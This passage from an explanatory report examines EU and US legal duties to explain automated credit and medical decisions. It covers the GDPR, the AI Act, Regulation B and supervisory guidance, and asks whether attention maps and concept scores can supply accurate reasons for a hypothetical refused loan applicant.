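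The Court answered that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how.

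Sending her the formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that helped Thompson most in the comparison of explanations for his refused loan.

The Austrian court had also asked how anyone could verify that such information is accurate. This question concerns faithfulness, because a customer can't effectively challenge a decision by disputing a reason that played no part in it.

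The main limit on these rights is the word "solely" in Article 22. If a loan officer reads Thompson's file and treats the model's output as one consideration among several, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Thompson loses the guaranteed right to information about its logic. If the officer just signs every refusal the model produces, the decision probably still counts as solely automated.

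### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act covers more decisions, because Article 86 also applies when a human decides on the basis of a system's output. It entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that assess people's creditworthiness or help judges research facts and law, but not most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as part of a medical device. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions.

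Nobody yet knows how detailed an Article 86 explanation must be. A bank could describe the system's role without examining the model's internals: "The software recommended refusal, and our staff follow its recommendation unless they find an error." The main elements of the decision are harder to explain, because if the model's output was the decision, they presumably include whatever led the model to produce that output.

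Article 13 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret the output. The company must also provide instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help to explain the output. A bank that rents a closed model depends on these instructions because it can't examine the activations itself.

The EU has given companies more time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk obligations. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The obligations for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

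Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so it is less clear whether the right to an explanation is also delayed until December 2027. For now, an applicant in the EU can rely more safely on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, is older and more concrete. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must be in writing and either give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The reasons must be the principal ones, and a letter that mentions only the bank's internal policy or a failure to reach the passing score is not enough.

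In other respects the regulation requires little. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. But the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.

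The interpretation describes two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. It can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Invented scores show how the choice can matter:

| | Credit history | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's points | 10 | 5 |
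| Average of applicants who only just passed | 14 | 12 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 13 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, Thompson lost 4 points on credit history and 7 on occupation, so occupation ranks first. Compared with all applicants, he lost 10 on credit history and 8 on occupation, so credit history ranks first. Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference applicant. The regulation allows some disagreement of this kind, but not a reason the system never used.

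If ethnicity was a principal reason for refusing Thompson, an accurate letter would have to include it, and the bank would be admitting to discrimination that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits. A bank that never investigates its model could, in good faith, send a plausible but wrong letter about credit history instead.

### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which were guidance for the agencies that enforce the law. When it published the first in May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. That circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), also covered explanations produced after the fact. Because these only approximate the model, a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible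 for some models.

Under the 2023 circular, which the CFPB (2024) later reprinted in the *Federal Register*, lenders could not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms if it didn't describe what the model had done. One of the circular's examples fits Thompson closely. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, a letter that cites insufficient income would probably break the law, even if the lender sees profession as a sign of future income.

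The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, and neither text exempts complex models. Lenders and applicants lost the bureau's published view of how the duty applies to algorithms, but a court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation itself.

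Some states go further. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A list of data doesn't show which items affected the decision, but it can help customers see what to ask about. Thompson, for example, would see the word "Caucasian" in his file and could ask why it was there.

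### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls its models. In April 2026, the three main US federal banking agencies replaced the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks check a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. Under the guidance, "interpretability measures" may be a practical alternative when the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate. This is one of the few official texts in which methods like concept scores clearly fit.

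The place is small, however. The guidance excludes generative AI, which probably covers a language model like the one in the mortgage experiment, even if the bank lets it answer only "A" or "B". The guidance is also mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that it plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

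The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The framework replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers familiar uses such as credit decisions. OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at the consequences of a failure rather than the system's technical sophistication. Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when rating the risk of a use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no enforceable standards either. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but the framework does not change banks' legal duties.

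Regulation B requires Thompson's bank to give him accurate reasons, but no supervisor prescribes how to get them from a language model.

The most detailed discussion by supervisors is *Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide. They observe that rules on model risk seldom mention explainability, but banks can hardly meet the requirements on validation and documentation without it. They also warn that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. They propose accepting some loss of explainability where a complex model performs much better, if the bank adds safeguards such as closer monitoring and human oversight. They suggest restricting the use of such models for calculating the capital that banks must hold.

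This trade is sensible for a supervisor, who is concerned with losses across a whole portfolio, but it helps a refused applicant less. Even with a model that predicts defaults extremely well, the bank may be unable to identify why Thompson was refused, and Regulation B has no exception for accurate models.

### Medical software

In the US, whether the FDA regulates medical software depends partly on whether the software's recommendations can be explained. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation results in plain language. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images,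 so the retinopathy and X-ray networks discussed earlier would count as devices.

In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They recommend that developers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Because the logic is included only when available, a developer can follow the principles without being able to explain individual outputs. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 similarly focuses on what users need to know, such as the inputs a model takes, how well it performs for different groups of patients and where it is likely to fail.

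The FDA's position is therefore close to that of Ghassemi and colleagues, who prefer rigorous validation to an explanation for each patient. Patients also have weaker claims to an explanation than borrowers. The FDA's recommendations give patients no right to the reasons for a diagnosis, Article 86 excludes most diagnostic devices, and the GDPR's right rarely helps because a doctor normally makes the final decision.

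### Trade secrets

Companies object that detailed explanations would let competitors copy their models and let applicants game them. This objection partly applies even to counterfactuals. In the invented loan example, Thompson learned that the bank would have approved him with 42 more points of credit score, $42,000 more income or a $42,000 smaller loan. A competitor could infer from these figures that the bank treats one point of credit score like $1,000 of income. With enough such letters, it could reconstruct much of a simple formula, though a large neural network would be far harder to copy this way.

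In the EU, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot simply refuse to provide it. The company has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The Court of Justice also held that a country may not have a general rule that excludes the right of access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

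The objection is weaker in the United States, at least for credit refusals, because the reasons given in a Regulation B notice, such as "occupation" or "credit history", reveal almost nothing to a competitor. Secrecy is a bigger problem between a bank and its vendors. The April 2026 guidance notes that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but says banks should still understand and validate what they buy. Doing so with a method such as TCAV would require the vendor's cooperation.

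### Attention maps as reasons

A lender could easily convert an attention map into a Regulation B notice. Software could take the four darkest words on Thompson's map, match them to categories and print "occupation, purpose of loan, income, credit score". The list would be acceptable in form, since the lender need not explain how each factor affected the decision.

When Liu and colleagues tested business reviews, the word with the largest raw attention weight counted against the prediction in 31% of cases. The rate could be higher or lower for loan applications, but a lender with a similar error rate would regularly cite, as reasons for a denial, facts that had actually helped the applicant. Even with a better method, the lender would need to check each reason by changing the fact it cites and running the model again.

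The form of attention maps is also a problem under the GDPR. A set of maps for thousands of attention heads resembles the step-by-step description that the Court of Justice considered insufficient. A single combined map is shorter, but it doesn't show the applicant whether a shaded word helped or hurt the application, or by how much.

### Concept scores as reasons

A concept score is easier to put into words because the concept has a name. But a TCAV score describes a whole class rather than an individual decision, so a bank that cited the same high-scoring concept in every refusal letter would give some applicants a false reason.

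The bank could instead calculate the sensitivity for Thompson alone, but this is still not a ranking of reasons. Sensitivity measures the effect of a small step along the concept, whereas a principal reason depends on how far the applicant actually is from some reference. An approximate contribution would be

$$\text{contribution}\approx S(x)\times\big[(a(x)-\bar a)\cdot v\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is Thompson's activation, $\bar a$ is the average activation of approved applicants, $v$ is the concept vector with length 1, and $S(x)$ is the sensitivity of the logit for refusal. If that logit has a sensitivity of 0.6 to unstable employment but Thompson is only 0.1 beyond the average in that direction, the contribution is 0.06. With a sensitivity of 0.2 to poor credit history and a distance of 2, the contribution is 0.4. Credit history would come first, although its sensitivity is only a third as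 large.

This calculation resembles the methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B, but it has every weakness of concept vectors. It assumes that the effect stays the same over the whole distance, that the two vectors don't overlap and that each represents the concept it is labeled with. The letter would also leave out any principal reason for which nobody had built a vector.

### Technical documentation and audits

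Both methods fit better in documents that experts read. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic and the technical measures that help people interpret its output. A supplier could report which concepts it tested, how it built the vectors, which layers gave conflicting results, and how often changing a concept by a natural amount changed a decision. An auditor could repeat such a test, but could not do so with only a picture of one attention map.

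The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A heatmap could qualify as such a tool, but the experiments with clinicians found little sign that heatmaps protect people from a model's mistakes. A supplier could therefore provide one without making the overseer any better at noticing errors. Testing the tool with its intended users would be more convincing evidence that they can interpret the output than simply providing the tool.

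Audits for discrimination are the clearest use for concept vectors. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refusal letter that cites employment records could be accurate without revealing that they act as such a proxy. An auditor with a vector for ethnicity could change only the employment history and check whether the model's activations shift in the vector's direction, then check whether undoing the shift changes the decision.

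Building the vector requires examples labelled by ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for using it to detect bias. Tripathy and Buckmann avoided the problem by inventing their applications, but a bank that did the same would still have to confirm that the vector works on real applications.
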